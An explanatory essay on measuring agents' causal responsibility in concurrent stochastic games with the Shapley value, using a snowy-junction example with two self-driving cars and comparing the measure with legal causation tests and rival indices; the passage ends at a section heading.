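# Assigning responsibility in concurrent stochastic games with the Shapley value, and trading it off against reward

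## Concurrent stochastic games, the Shapley value and Nash equilibrium

Responsibility attribution is the problem of deciding how much of an outcome to attribute to each agent who helped cause it. This is difficult when agents act simultaneously and chance affects what follows, because no single choice settles the result. Mu and Najib (2026) propose a numerical measure for such cases in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. They model the situation as a concurrent stochastic game, in which agents choose simultaneously under uncertainty, and divide responsibility with the Shapley value, a rule that economists use to split a joint total. They then look for Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour, among agents who care about responsibility as well as reward. They do not offer the measure as an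 account of moral responsibility, on which they see no clear consensus.

The running example is a crash between two self-driving cars. Car 1, travelling west, and car 2, travelling north, are approaching an uncontrolled junction in snow. Each car can brake or carry on. When it brakes, car 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2, and car 2 with probability 0.6. Each car's objective is to reach its destination quickly, but a crash carries a large penalty.

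If the cars collide, which one is more responsible depends on what each car did and, Mu and Najib argue, on what each could have done. They imagine a variant in which car 2 can stop with certainty. If both cars randomise in the same way between braking and carrying on, and then crash, they think it seems reasonable to hold car 2 more responsible, because it could have guaranteed by itself that there would be no crash.

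### The game, piece by piece

A concurrent stochastic game has these parts:

- a finite set of agents, here the two cars;
- a finite set of states, one of them initial. The junction needs three: $s_0$, in which the cars approach; $s_1$, in which they have crashed; and $s_2$, in which they have avoided each other;
- for each agent and each state, a non-empty set of available actions. In $s_0$ each car has two, braking and not braking;
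- a transition function, which takes a state and a joint action (one action for every agent) and returns a probability for each possible next state;
- labels that record which basic facts hold in which state, such as "crash" in $s_1$.

For the junction, the transition function in $s_0$ comes to four rows.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Probability of a crash | Probability of no crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| carries on | carries on | 1 | 0 |
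| brakes | carries on | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| carries on | brakes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| brakes | brakes | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Once in $s_1$ or $s_2$, the game stays there whatever the cars do. The rows assume that one car stopping is enough to prevent the crash and that the two braking failures are independent, so both cars slide through with probability $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. Mu and Najib do not state these assumptions, but their figures require them.

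In a concurrent game, agents choose their actions at the same time, whereas in a turn-based game only one agent controls each state. A turn-based model of the junction would let car 2 observe whether car 1 had braked before choosing its own action. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, consider the concurrent version more realistic for interacting agents, who usually have to act without knowing what the others are doing at that moment. It is also more general, since a turn-based game is a concurrent game in which at most one agent has a real choice in any state.

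### Strategies, Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A strategy specifies how an agent acts. Mu and Najib consider only memoryless strategies, which assign a probability to each available action in each state, regardless of how the game got there. A strategy is pure if it always puts probability 1 on a single action, and mixed otherwise. At the junction only $s_0$ matters, so a single number $x_i$, the probability that car $i$ brakes, describes that car's strategy. A strategy profile is one strategy for every agent, here the pair $(x_1, x_2)$.

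Restricting agents to memoryless strategies loses nothing at a junction where each car decides once, but it can rule out better strategies in longer games with a deadline. An agent may do best to wait in a state when it has ten steps left but gamble in the same state when it has one, and a memoryless strategy must treat the two situations alike. Mu and Najib acknowledge that outcomes with a time limit may require memory and leave the extension to future work.

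A full strategy profile leaves nobody with anything to decide. What remains is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The probability of a particular path through it is a product taken over the steps. Each step contributes the probability that the agents choose the joint action in question, multiplied by the probability that this action leads to the next state on the path. (The formula that Mu and Najib print shows only the first of these factors, but their worked values include both.)

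For the junction the calculation is short. Car 1 fails to stop in either of two ways: it does not brake, with probability $1 - x_1$, or it brakes and slides, with probability $0.2x_1$. Together these make $1 - 0.8x_1$. The same reasoning gives $1 - 0.4x_2$ for car 2. The cars choose independently and crash only if neither stops, so

$$P(\text{crash}) = (1 - 0.8x_1)(1 - 0.4x_2).$$

If both cars brake half the time, the crash probability is $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. The general expression expands to $1 - 0.8x_1 - 0.4x_2 + 0.32x_1x_2$, and the last term makes it hard to divide the result between the cars. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers the crash probability by 0.08 if car 2 never brakes, but only by 0.048 if car 2 always brakes. Some crashes would be prevented by either car's braking, so car 1's contribution depends on how often car 2 brakes.

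Fixing the strategies of some agents and leaving the rest free turns the game into a Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker picks an action in each state and chance determines the next state. For example, if car 1 brakes with probability 0.5, it fails to stop with probability 0.6. Car 2, which is free to choose, then faces a crash probability of 0.6 if it carries on and $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ if it brakes. If several agents remain free and share a goal, such as preventing the crash, they count as one decision-maker choosing a joint action.

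Optimising against fixed strategies is easier than playing a game in which both sides are still choosing, because mixing two actions against a fixed strategy never does better than the better of them. Santos (2020) shows in *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties* that when a coalition must guard against opponents who can respond, each state contains a small game. The coalition may then need to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who never randomises can always be beaten.

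### Outcomes and rewards

In this theory, responsibility is for an outcome, which is an event within a fixed number of steps. Examples are "a crash in the next step", "a crash within $k$ steps", "no crash throughout the next $k$ steps", and "one condition holds until another comes true, within $k$ steps". Mu and Najib write outcomes as formulas of a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how events unfold over time. At the junction, a crash within two steps has the same probability as a crash in the next step, because cars that have avoided each other cannot crash later.

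The time limit matters in larger games. Santos models two robots that start in opposite corners of a grid and each try to reach the other's starting corner, with obstacles that sometimes push them off course. A typical outcome is that robot 1 reaches its goal within 10 steps without crashing. The probability of this outcome is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 on every path where it happens and 0 on every other path.

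Agents also collect rewards. A reward structure attaches one number to being in a state, $r_S$, and another to taking a joint action, $r_A$. The cumulative reward over $k$ steps is their sum along the path. In Santos's version, where the action reward may depend on the state,

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \big( r_A(s_j, a_j) + r_S(s_j) \big),$$

with $s_j$ the state and $a_j$ the joint action at step $j$. The sum stops just before the state that the game reaches at step $k$, which is easy to overlook. Take some invented figures: car 1 earns 10 for carrying on at the junction, nothing for braking, and $-15$ for being in the crash state. Over one step its expected reward is $10(1 - x_1)$ and the crash does not count at all. Over two steps it is

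$$10(1 - x_1) - 15(1 - 0.8x_1)(1 - 0.4x_2).$$

With these figures, car 1's better choice depends on what car 2 does. If car 2 never brakes, car 1's expected reward is $-5$ for carrying on and $-3$ for braking. If car 2 always brakes, it is $1$ for carrying on and $-1.8$ for braking.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from a different branch of game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, a survey of formal methods for explaining system behaviour, describe its original purpose as fairly distributing a surplus that several producers had created jointly. A cooperative game is a function $g$ that assigns a number to every coalition, which is any set of players, including the empty set and the set of all players. The number $g(J)$ is the amount that the players in $J$ can secure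 by working together. The standard definition gives the empty coalition the value 0.

Imagine the players arriving one at a time, in some order. Each arrival raises (or lowers) the value of the coalition already present, and this change is the newcomer's marginal contribution. A player's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over all possible orders. With $n$ players forming the set $N$, the share of player $i$ is

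$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \sum_{J \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|J|!\,(n - |J| - 1)!}{n!} \,\big( g(J \cup \{i\}) - g(J) \big).$$

The fraction is the share of the $n!$ possible arrival orders in which exactly the members of $J$ arrive before player $i$. There are $|J|!\,(n-|J|-1)!$ such orders, since the players before $i$ can arrive in any order among themselves, and so can the players after $i$.

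In a bakery, for example, player A owns the oven and earns 60 a day alone. B and C are bakers who earn nothing without an oven, whether alone or together. A and B together earn 120, A and C earn 90, and all three earn 180.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 90 | 0 |
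| C, B, A | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 115 | 40 | 25 |

The shares add up to 180, the full takings. A gets the most because the bakers can do nothing without the oven, but not everything, because the oven earns far less without the bakers. The formula gives the same 40 for B without a list of orders. B adds 60 when only A is present (weight 1/6), 90 when A and C are both present (weight 1/3), and nothing otherwise, so B's share is $\frac{1}{6} \cdot 60 + \frac{1}{3} \cdot 90 = 10 + 30 = 40$.

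Why this average and not some other? Lloyd Shapley's answer, from 1953, was axiomatic. In their usual modern wording the axioms are:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the coalition of all players.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
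- Additivity: if two games with the same players are added together, coalition by coalition, each player's share in the sum is the sum of its shares in the two games.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. Baier and colleagues attribute its appeal partly to this uniqueness and partly to how widely it seems to apply. The formula doesn't require the players to be people or the amounts to be money, and researchers have used it to measure how strongly each input affects a machine-learning model's prediction. It also works if the empty coalition has a value other than 0, because the calculation uses only differences between coalitions' values. The shares then add up to $g(N) - g(\varnothing)$.

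### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

In a cooperative game, the coalition values are given, but how self-interested agents would behave is not specified. To model their behaviour, we return to games in which each player has actions and a utility, a number the player tries to maximize. Santos uses the prisoner's dilemma as an example, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the table lists player 1's utility first and player 2's second.

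| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

A player's best response is a strategy that maximizes their expected utility given the other players' strategies. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets −3 by defecting and −4 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore player 1's best response in both cases and, by symmetry, player 2's too.

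A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. This makes the profile stable, but its stability is not evidence that it is good for any player. In the prisoner's dilemma's only equilibrium, both players defect and get −3 each, although each would get −1 if both cooperated.

Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever they show, one player would have done better by showing the other side. The equilibrium is for both to show heads with probability $1/2$. If player 1 shows heads with probability $p$, player 2 expects $1 - 2p$ from heads and $2p - 1$ from tails, and will always choose the better side unless the two are equal, which happens only at $p = 1/2$. In any equilibrium, a player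 who mixes several actions must expect the same utility from each of them, or it would drop the worse ones. With the invented rewards above, car 1 is indifferent between braking and carrying on only when car 2 brakes with probability 5/12.

Other games have several equilibria, which can give the players very different utilities. Kwiatkowska and colleagues analyse a stag hunt, in which hunters who cooperate can catch a stag but a hunter who cooperates alone gets nothing. One hunter plays against a coalition of two. If nobody cooperates, the single hunter gets a utility of 2 and the coalition gets 4. If everybody cooperates, they get 6 and 9 respectively. Both profiles are equilibria, and there is a third in mixed strategies. One way to choose among them is to take the equilibrium with the largest total utility, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues call a social welfare equilibrium.

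The same definitions apply to concurrent stochastic games if expected cumulative reward replaces the numbers in the table. An agent then deviates by replacing its whole strategy, including its action probabilities in every state. The plain definition requires only that no agent can gain by deviating when play starts in the initial state, so an equilibrium may include foolish behaviour in states that the agents never reach. Kwiatkowska and colleagues exclude this by using subgame-perfect equilibria, which are equilibria from every state.

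## How the degree of responsibility is defined and calculated

Mu and Najib's definition descends from a legal test for causation. Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which a defendant's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The test fails when there was more than enough to cause the harm. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have been enough alone. Without one fire, the other would still have burned it down, so neither was a cause under the but-for test. Courts do not accept this result. If two culpable people started the fires, both are liable, according to the same entry.

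In *Causation in Tort Law*, the legal scholar Richard Wright (1985) proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. The first fire is a cause because it is enough to burn the house down when combined with oxygen, dry timber and a standing house, and those other conditions are not enough without it. The second fire is also a cause, as part of a different set.

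Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace the idea to a 1959 treatise by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They show that it also handles cases where no single contribution is necessary or sufficient. Suppose three people vote for a motion that needs two votes. The motion would still have passed if any one of them had voted against it, and none of them could have passed it alone, but each vote is a necessary element of a sufficient pair.

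### The yes-or-no version

Mu and Najib replace Wright's conditions with agents' strategies. Under a given strategy profile, agent $i$ is responsible for an outcome if there is a coalition $J$, not containing $i$, for which two things are true:

- if agent $i$ and the agents in $J$ keep their strategies, the outcome is certain whatever everyone else does;
- if only the agents in $J$ keep their strategies, the outcome is not certain.

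The coalition $J$ may be empty, in which case agent $i$ can guarantee the outcome alone. Background conditions such as oxygen or snow don't need to appear in the set because the game's transition function already includes their effects.

Suppose neither car brakes at the junction, so a crash is certain. If car 2 keeps its strategy, car 1 can brake and reduce the crash probability to 0.2. If car 1 keeps its strategy, car 2 can reduce the probability to 0.6. Each car is therefore a necessary element of the sufficient set {car 1, car 2}, and both are responsible.

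This differs from Wright's test, whose sets consist of conditions that actually held, because Mu and Najib's coalitions must guarantee the outcome whatever the other agents might have done. In a case Wright and Puppe discuss, a victim drinks poison that has no antidote, but someone beheads her before it takes effect. On Wright's account the poison did not cause her death, because the process by which it would have killed her never finished. On the coalition version the poisoner is responsible for her dying within, say, a day, because the poisoner's strategy made that outcome certain.

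Using whole strategies as the elements also settles a case on which Wright and Puppe disagree. A motion needs $2N$ votes; X casts $2N$ votes for it and Y casts $N$. Wright counts Y's votes as a cause because X's votes can enter the set under the description "at least $N$", which makes Y's votes necessary to complete it. Puppe objects that X's actual votes were enough by themselves. The coalition version does not allow Wright's redescription. X's strategy alone guarantees that the motion passes and Y's alone guarantees nothing, so Y is not responsible. Mu and Najib therefore reach the same answer as Puppe, but their definition does not depend on her reasons.

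### Coalition values

The quantitative version replaces certainty with probability. For a strategy profile $\sigma$ and an outcome $\varphi$, the coalition value of $J$ is the lowest probability of the outcome when the agents in $J$ keep their strategies and all others act to prevent it:

$$v(J) = \min_{\tau_{-J}} P\big(\varphi \mid \sigma_J, \tau_{-J}\big).$$

Here $\sigma_J$ stands for the strategies that the agents in $J$ keep, and $\tau_{-J}$ for any strategies that the others might adopt. Since $\sigma_J$ is fixed, the other agents face a Markov decision process in which they try together to avoid the outcome. If $J$ contains every agent, $v(J)$ is the outcome's probability under the profile. If $J$ is empty, $v(J)$ is the lowest probability of the outcome that all the agents could achieve together.

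The definition assumes that agents outside the coalition try to prevent the outcome, because the aim is to isolate the risk that the coalition's own conduct creates. In the case of a crash, other agents' bad driving must not add to that risk. Any risk that remains after the others have done their best comes from the coalition's strategies or from chance. If the outsiders instead kept their actual strategies, every coalition would have the same value, the actual probability of the outcome, and no agent would make a marginal contribution. If they tried to bring the outcome about, every coalition would have the value 1 when neither car brakes, and again neither car would make a marginal contribution.

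It is a strong assumption that the outsiders coordinate perfectly and know the strategies they are responding to. This makes no difference at the junction, where braking is the best way to avoid a crash whatever the other car does, but it matters in games where the safe action for one agent depends on another's choice.

### The two cars when neither brakes

An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value in the game formed by the coalition values. With two agents there are two orders of arrival, so

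$$D_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big],$$

and $D_2$ is the same with the cars exchanged.

If neither car brakes, $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. Car 1 alone has value 0.6, because car 2 would brake to prevent the crash but slide with probability 0.6. Car 2 alone has value 0.2, because car 1 would brake but slide with probability 0.2. The empty coalition has value 0.12, the probability that both cars slide when both brake.

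| Order of arrival | Car 1 adds | Car 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, car 2 | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 |
| Car 2, car 1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Mu and Najib call the total to be distributed the attributable value. It is the outcome's probability under the profile minus the lowest probability that all agents could achieve together, or $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\varnothing)$. Here it is $1 - 0.12 = 0.88$, the sum of the two cars' shares, $0.64 + 0.24$. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because two careful drivers would still have run that risk in the snow.

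Both cars did the same thing, yet car 1's degree is more than twice car 2's. With two agents, subtracting one formula from the other leaves

$$D_1 - D_2 = v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}),$$

which is $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. When car 1 carries on, the only remaining protection is car 2's unreliable braking. When car 2 carries on, car 1 can still prevent most crashes. Car 1 wasted the better chance of avoiding the collision, and so it gets the larger share.

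Mu and Najib thought car 2 should be more responsible in the variant where it can stop with certainty, and the measure also gives this result. Suppose each car brakes half the time, and car 1 still slides with probability 0.2. The coalition values are then 0.3 for both cars together, 0 for car 1 alone, 0.1 for car 2 alone and 0 for the empty coalition, so car 1's degree is 0.1 and car 2's is 0.2. Psychologists have tested whether people also blame the more skilled agent more.

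A degree is an amount of probability, not a percentage of the blame. Someone who wanted to split a repair bill would have to divide each degree by the attributable value. When neither car brakes, this gives car 1 about 73 per cent of the bill and car 2 about 27 per cent.

### Any mixture of braking and carrying on

The same calculation works for any braking probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$, which make the cars fail to stop with probabilities $1 - 0.8x_1$ and $1 - 0.4x_2$. An outsider who wants to prevent the crash always brakes, so the coalition values are

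$$\begin{aligned}
v(\{1,2\}) &= (1 - 0.8x_1)(1 - 0.4x_2), & v(\{1\}) &= 0.6(1 - 0.8x_1),\\
v(\{2\}) &= 0.2(1 - 0.4x_2), & v(\varnothing) &= 0.12.
\end{aligned}$$

If car 1 joins first, it adds $0.6(1 - 0.8x_1) - 0.12 = 0.48(1 - x_1)$. If it joins second, it adds $(0.8 - 0.8x_1)(1 - 0.4x_2) = 0.8(1 - x_1)(1 - 0.4x_2)$. The average of the two is

$$D_1 = (1 - x_1)(0.64 - 0.16x_2).$$

Car 2 adds $0.08(1 - x_2)$ if it joins first and $0.4(1 - x_2)(1 - 0.8x_1)$ if it joins second, which gives

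$$D_2 = (1 - x_2)(0.24 - 0.16x_1).$$

As a check, the two expressions add up to

$$0.88 - 0.8x_1 - 0.4x_2 + 0.32x_1x_2.$$

This is exactly the crash probability minus the unavoidable 0.12.

| Strategy profile | Probability of a crash | Attributable value | Car 1's degree | Car 2's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither brakes | 1 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Only car 1 brakes | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
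| Only car 2 brakes | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Both brake | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each brakes half the time | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Each car can reduce its degree of responsibility to 0 by always braking, whatever the other car does. If it does not brake, its degree depends partly on the other car. When car 1 carries on, its degree is 0.64 if car 2 also carries on and 0.48 if car 2 brakes, because car 2's braking prevents some of the crashes that car 1 would otherwise have helped to cause.

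The definition also works for welcome outcomes. Suppose the outcome is "no crash in the next step" and both cars brake. Agents outside a coalition now try to prevent safe passage by carrying on. The coalition values are 0.88 for both cars, 0.8 for car 1, 0.4 for car 2 and 0 for the empty coalition, and the degrees of responsibility are again 0.64 for car 1 and 0.24 for car 2. They match because a coalition's value for safe passage when both cars brake is 1 minus the remaining agents' value for a crash when neither does. Each agent's marginal contribution to safe passage therefore equals its marginal contribution to a crash when the agents join in the reverse order. Since the Shapley value averages over all orders, the degrees are the same.

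### Why a degree is never negative

No agent can have a negative degree, in this example or in any other concurrent stochastic game. Take any coalition $J$ and any agent $i$ outside it. To calculate $v(J)$, we look for the lowest probability of the outcome over all strategies of the agents outside $J$, including agent $i$. To calculate $v(J \cup \{i\})$, we do the same but require agent $i$ to keep its actual strategy $\sigma_i$. Every combination of strategies that is possible in the second search is also possible in the first, since agent $i$ could have chosen $\sigma_i$ there. A minimum over a larger set of possibilities cannot be higher than a minimum over part of that set, so

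$$v(J) \le v(J \cup \{i\}).$$

Every marginal contribution is therefore at least 0. An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value, a weighted average of these contributions with positive weights, so it is also at least 0. It equals 0 only if the agent adds nothing to any coalition. Since the degrees sum to the attributable value, which is at most 1, no agent's degree can exceed that value.

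The measure compares an agent's conduct with a baseline, the most preventive conduct available, which no agent can improve on. An unusually careful driver therefore gets a degree of 0 for the crash, the same as a driver who does just enough to match the best available strategy. The measure gives no credit for making a crash less likely than people would normally expect.

The proof also exposes an error in Mu and Najib's paper. In an example about equilibria, they consider a crash in the next step and give car 1 a degree of 0, whatever the cars do, and car 2 a degree of $0.2x_1 - 0.32x_1x_2$. If both cars always brake, car 2's degree would be $-0.12$, which is impossible. If neither brakes, both degrees would be 0, but Mu and Najib calculate 0.64 and 0.24 for that profile.

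### Where the yes-or-no and quantitative versions disagree

If only car 2 brakes, a crash has probability 0.6. No coalition guarantees a crash, not even both cars together, so nobody is responsible under the yes-or-no version. Under the quantitative version, car 1 has degree 0.48, the entire attributable value. This seems the better answer, since car 1 could have reduced the crash probability from 0.6 to 0.12 by braking.

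The yes-or-no version is also unstable. If neither car ever brakes, both are responsible. If each brakes one time in a hundred, neither is responsible, even though the crash probability is still about 0.988. The degrees of responsibility fall only slightly, from 0.64 to about 0.632 for car 1 and from 0.24 to about 0.236 for car 2.

Any agent that meets the yes-or-no test also has a positive degree of responsibility, because some coalition's value rises from below 1 to 1 when the agent joins, and none of the agent's other marginal contributions can be negative. An agent that made an outcome more likely without helping to make it certain also has a positive degree, even though it fails the yes-or-no test.

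Fumerton and Kress (2001) had already raised the underlying difficulty against Wright. In *Causation and the Law*, they argue that his test presupposes a deterministic universe, because if no set of conditions is sufficient for an effect, nothing can be a necessary element of a sufficient set. Wright and Puppe mention the problem in a footnote and reply that even if physical processes are probabilistic at the smallest scale, the world is only partly indeterministic, and an account of causation based on laws still applies to it.

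Their reply is partly convincing in the junction example if the cars did collide, because we then know that car 2 braked and slid. The slide is an actual condition, and together with car 1 carrying on, it was sufficient for the crash. Car 1's conduct was necessary for that set to be sufficient, so it is a cause under Wright's original test. It can't count as a cause under Mu and Najib's yes-or-no version, because the sets in that version can contain only strategies, and the slide is a chance event. Much of the gap therefore comes from the adaptation, and would exist even if Fumerton and Kress were wrong about Wright.

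### A property of the profile, whatever chance then did

The quantitative degree of responsibility is defined using only probabilities calculated from the strategy profile and the game, so it doesn't depend on which chance events actually occur. For example, if car 1 carries on and car 2 brakes, car 1's degree of responsibility for a crash is 0.48 whether car 2 slides into it or stops in time to avoid a crash.

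The degrees also don't depend on how chance within the strategies turns out. Suppose each car brakes half the time. In one run both brake and both slide; in another neither brakes. The degrees are 0.28 and 0.08 in both runs, although most people would want to know which run had occurred before assigning any responsibility. The same strategy profile also gives the cars degrees of 0.36 and 0.16 for safe passage, so each car is responsible to some degree for both the crash and its absence, although only one of these can happen.

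Mu and Najib call their notion backward, or retrospective, in the sense that it compares a given strategy profile with alternatives. Unlike some other definitions, it does not start from a run that actually occurred, such as a particular accident.

Wright would probably not accept the result as a measure of causation. In *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility* (1987), he criticises economists who had called a condition a "probabilistic cause" because it made a harm more likely. He argues that evidence that someone raised the risk of an injury is at most evidence that they caused a risk, not that they caused the injury, especially when no injury has occurred. Courts therefore expect a claimant to rule out other plausible explanations as well as show that the defendant's act made the injury more likely. By this standard, 0.48 measures how much avoidable risk car 1 created, not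 whether it caused a given crash.

Courts do sometimes use probability, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists cases in which a court denies causation because the defendant's act did not raise the probability of the harm, even though the harm would not have happened without that act. It also notes that courts sometimes use the strength of a causal connection to divide liability between several people. According to Wright and Puppe, when nobody can prove who caused an injury, some courts make defendants pay in proportion to the statistical probability that they caused it. Wright and Puppe regard this as second-best justice, for cases where proof is usually impossible.

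The measure does not depend on how chance events turn out. This is useful to an engineer choosing between driving policies, because a policy that creates a high avoidable risk deserves the same assessment whether or not its first test ended in a collision. But the measure leaves out evidence that matters to an insurer settling a claim after one crash, such as whether car 2's brakes failed.

### Intention, knowledge and blame

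The degree also does not depend on why an agent acted as it did. A driver who wants to hit the other car, a driver who is looking at a phone, and an ambulance driver who has a good reason not to stop all carry on with probability 1, and they receive the same degree. The game's rewards can represent such reasons, but they are not used to calculate the coalition values.

The degree of responsibility also does not depend on what the agents knew. For example, two cars meet head-on in a lane. Each must move to the north or the south side, and they crash only if they choose the same side. Both choose north. The crash is certain given their strategies, but either car could have prevented it by going south. The coalition of both cars has value 1 and every other coalition has value 0, so each car has degree 0.5. The calculation treats going south as an option each car had, even though neither could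 know which side the other would take and could have chosen correctly only by luck.

An agent's degree of responsibility depends on what it is able to do, but not on how it came to have that ability. Suppose car 2 has no working brakes. Its action then makes no difference to the crash, so its degree is 0 whatever it does. If car 1 carries on, its degree is the entire attributable value, which is now 0.8. This result is strange if car 2's owner had ignored the brakes for a year. The modeller can fix this by starting the game earlier and including brake repair among the owner's possible actions, so the degrees depend on where the modeller starts the game.

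Wright would put most of these matters outside causation. He divides responsibility in tort law into three inquiries: whether the defendant behaved wrongfully, whether the wrongful aspect of the conduct contributed to the injury, and whether some principle absolves the defendant anyway. Only the second inquiry is causal, and it is the only one his test is meant to answer. He illustrates this with the nursery rhyme about a kingdom lost for want of a horseshoe nail. The missing nail was a cause of the kingdom's fall, since the kingdom would have survived with the nail in place, but it doesn't follow that the nail, or whoever lost it, was responsible.

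Mu and Najib accept a similar limit when they decline to offer an account of moral responsibility. But they describe the degree of responsibility as a measure of an agent's accountability, which usually implies a duty to answer for what one did. The calculation does not establish such a duty. Car 1's 0.64 is the average amount by which its failure to brake raised the lowest achievable crash probability. Judging blame would require facts about the drivers that the game does not contain.

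## How rival definitions of responsibility fare on test cases

Other researchers have proposed different ways to measure an agent's part in an outcome, and they mostly argue for them with small invented cases, such as a committee vote or two people throwing stones at a bottle. A case counts against a definition if nearly everyone agrees on the answer and the definition gives the opposite one. It is much weaker evidence if people disagree, and it can rarely settle exact numbers, since few people have a firm view on whether a share should be 3/5 or 2/3. Many cases also leave out details that matter, such as what each person knew. Sometimes two definitions disagree about a case because they measure different things, and then the case refutes neither.

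The main test case is overdetermination, where the agents together do more than enough to cause the harm. Three factories, A, B and C, release solvent into a lake on the same night. Each release alone would kill all the fish, and each factory could have stored its waste instead.

### But-for, Shapley and Banzhaf

Under the but-for test, nobody is responsible, as with the two fires, because the fish would have died even if any one factory had stored its waste. A numerical version of the test measures how much an agent could have lowered the probability of the harm by changing only its own conduct. This but-for effect is 0 for every factory, although the three together could have saved the fish.

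Under Mu and Najib's definition, each factory's degree of responsibility is 1/3. Every coalition with at least one member has value 1, and the empty coalition has value 0. The first factory to join therefore adds 1, and the others add nothing. Each factory joins first in a third of the orders.

The Banzhaf index, a 1965 measure of power, uses the same marginal contributions but averages them over coalitions instead of orders. With $n$ agents, each coalition that an agent could join has weight $1/2^{n-1}$, as *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) explains. Factory A could join four coalitions: the empty one, B alone, C alone, or B and C. It adds 1 only to the empty one, so its index is 1/4. The three indices add up to 3/4, which leaves a quarter of the harm unassigned even though the harm is certain to occur. This gap is a problem when dividing a clean-up bill,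 though it hardly matters when comparing the power of committee members.

The but-for effects add up to too much at the junction, whereas they add up to too little on the lake. If neither car brakes, car 1 could have lowered the crash probability by 0.8 and car 2 by 0.4. These effects sum to 1.2, but the attributable value is only 0.88. To see why, suppose it were randomly determined in advance whether each car would stop if it braked. With probability $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ both would have stopped, so either car could have prevented the crash alone, and both but-for effects count these cases in full. The Shapley value splits them equally, which gives $0.8 - 0.16 = 0.64$ for car 1 and $0.4 - 0.16 = 0.24$ for car 2. The Banzhaf index gives the same figures here because both averages use the same weights when there are two agents.

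### How close an agent was to being decisive

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines an agent's degree of responsibility as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome would depend on the agent. It compares an election won 11–0 with one won 6–5. Any of the winner's voters could have reversed the 6–5 result, so each has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, each has degree 1/6 because five others would have to switch first.

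Factory A would be decisive for the lake only if B and C both stored their waste. Its degree of responsibility is therefore 1/3, the same as its Shapley value, but the two match by coincidence and would differ if the doses changed. In every row below, all three factories release solvent.

| What kills the fish | But-for effect | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Chockler and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
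| Any one release | 0 each | 1/3 each | 1/4 each | 1/3 each |
| Any two releases | 0 each | 1/3 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Only all three together | 1 each | 1/3 each | 1/4 each | 1 each |
| C's release alone, or A's and B's together | 0 each | A and B 1/6, C 2/3 | A and B 1/4, C 3/4 | 1/2 each |

The Shapley value gives each factory 1/3 in the first three rows. The factories are interchangeable and the total is 1, so any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must do the same. Chockler and Halpern's degree disagrees with the Shapley value because it doesn't divide a fixed total. Someone who thinks a factory bears more responsibility when it could have saved the fish by itself will prefer this degree. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) observe in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* that it allows comparisons between different situations, whereas their Shapley shares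 only compare agents within one game.

Chockler and Halpern's definition has more trouble with the last row. C released enough to kill the fish alone, while A and B each released half as much, yet all three get 1/2 because one change is enough to make any of them decisive. The degree doesn't reflect that C has more ways to be decisive than A or B. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*. Under a rule of this kind, an agent who is decisive in a single small coalition can get more responsibility than one who is decisive in hundreds of slightly larger ones.

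The row does not establish that 2/3 is the right figure for C. Rescaling the Banzhaf indices to add up to 1 gives C 3/5, and it is hard to think of an intuition that would decide between the two figures, so the choice has to rest on the axioms.

### Groups that could have acted differently

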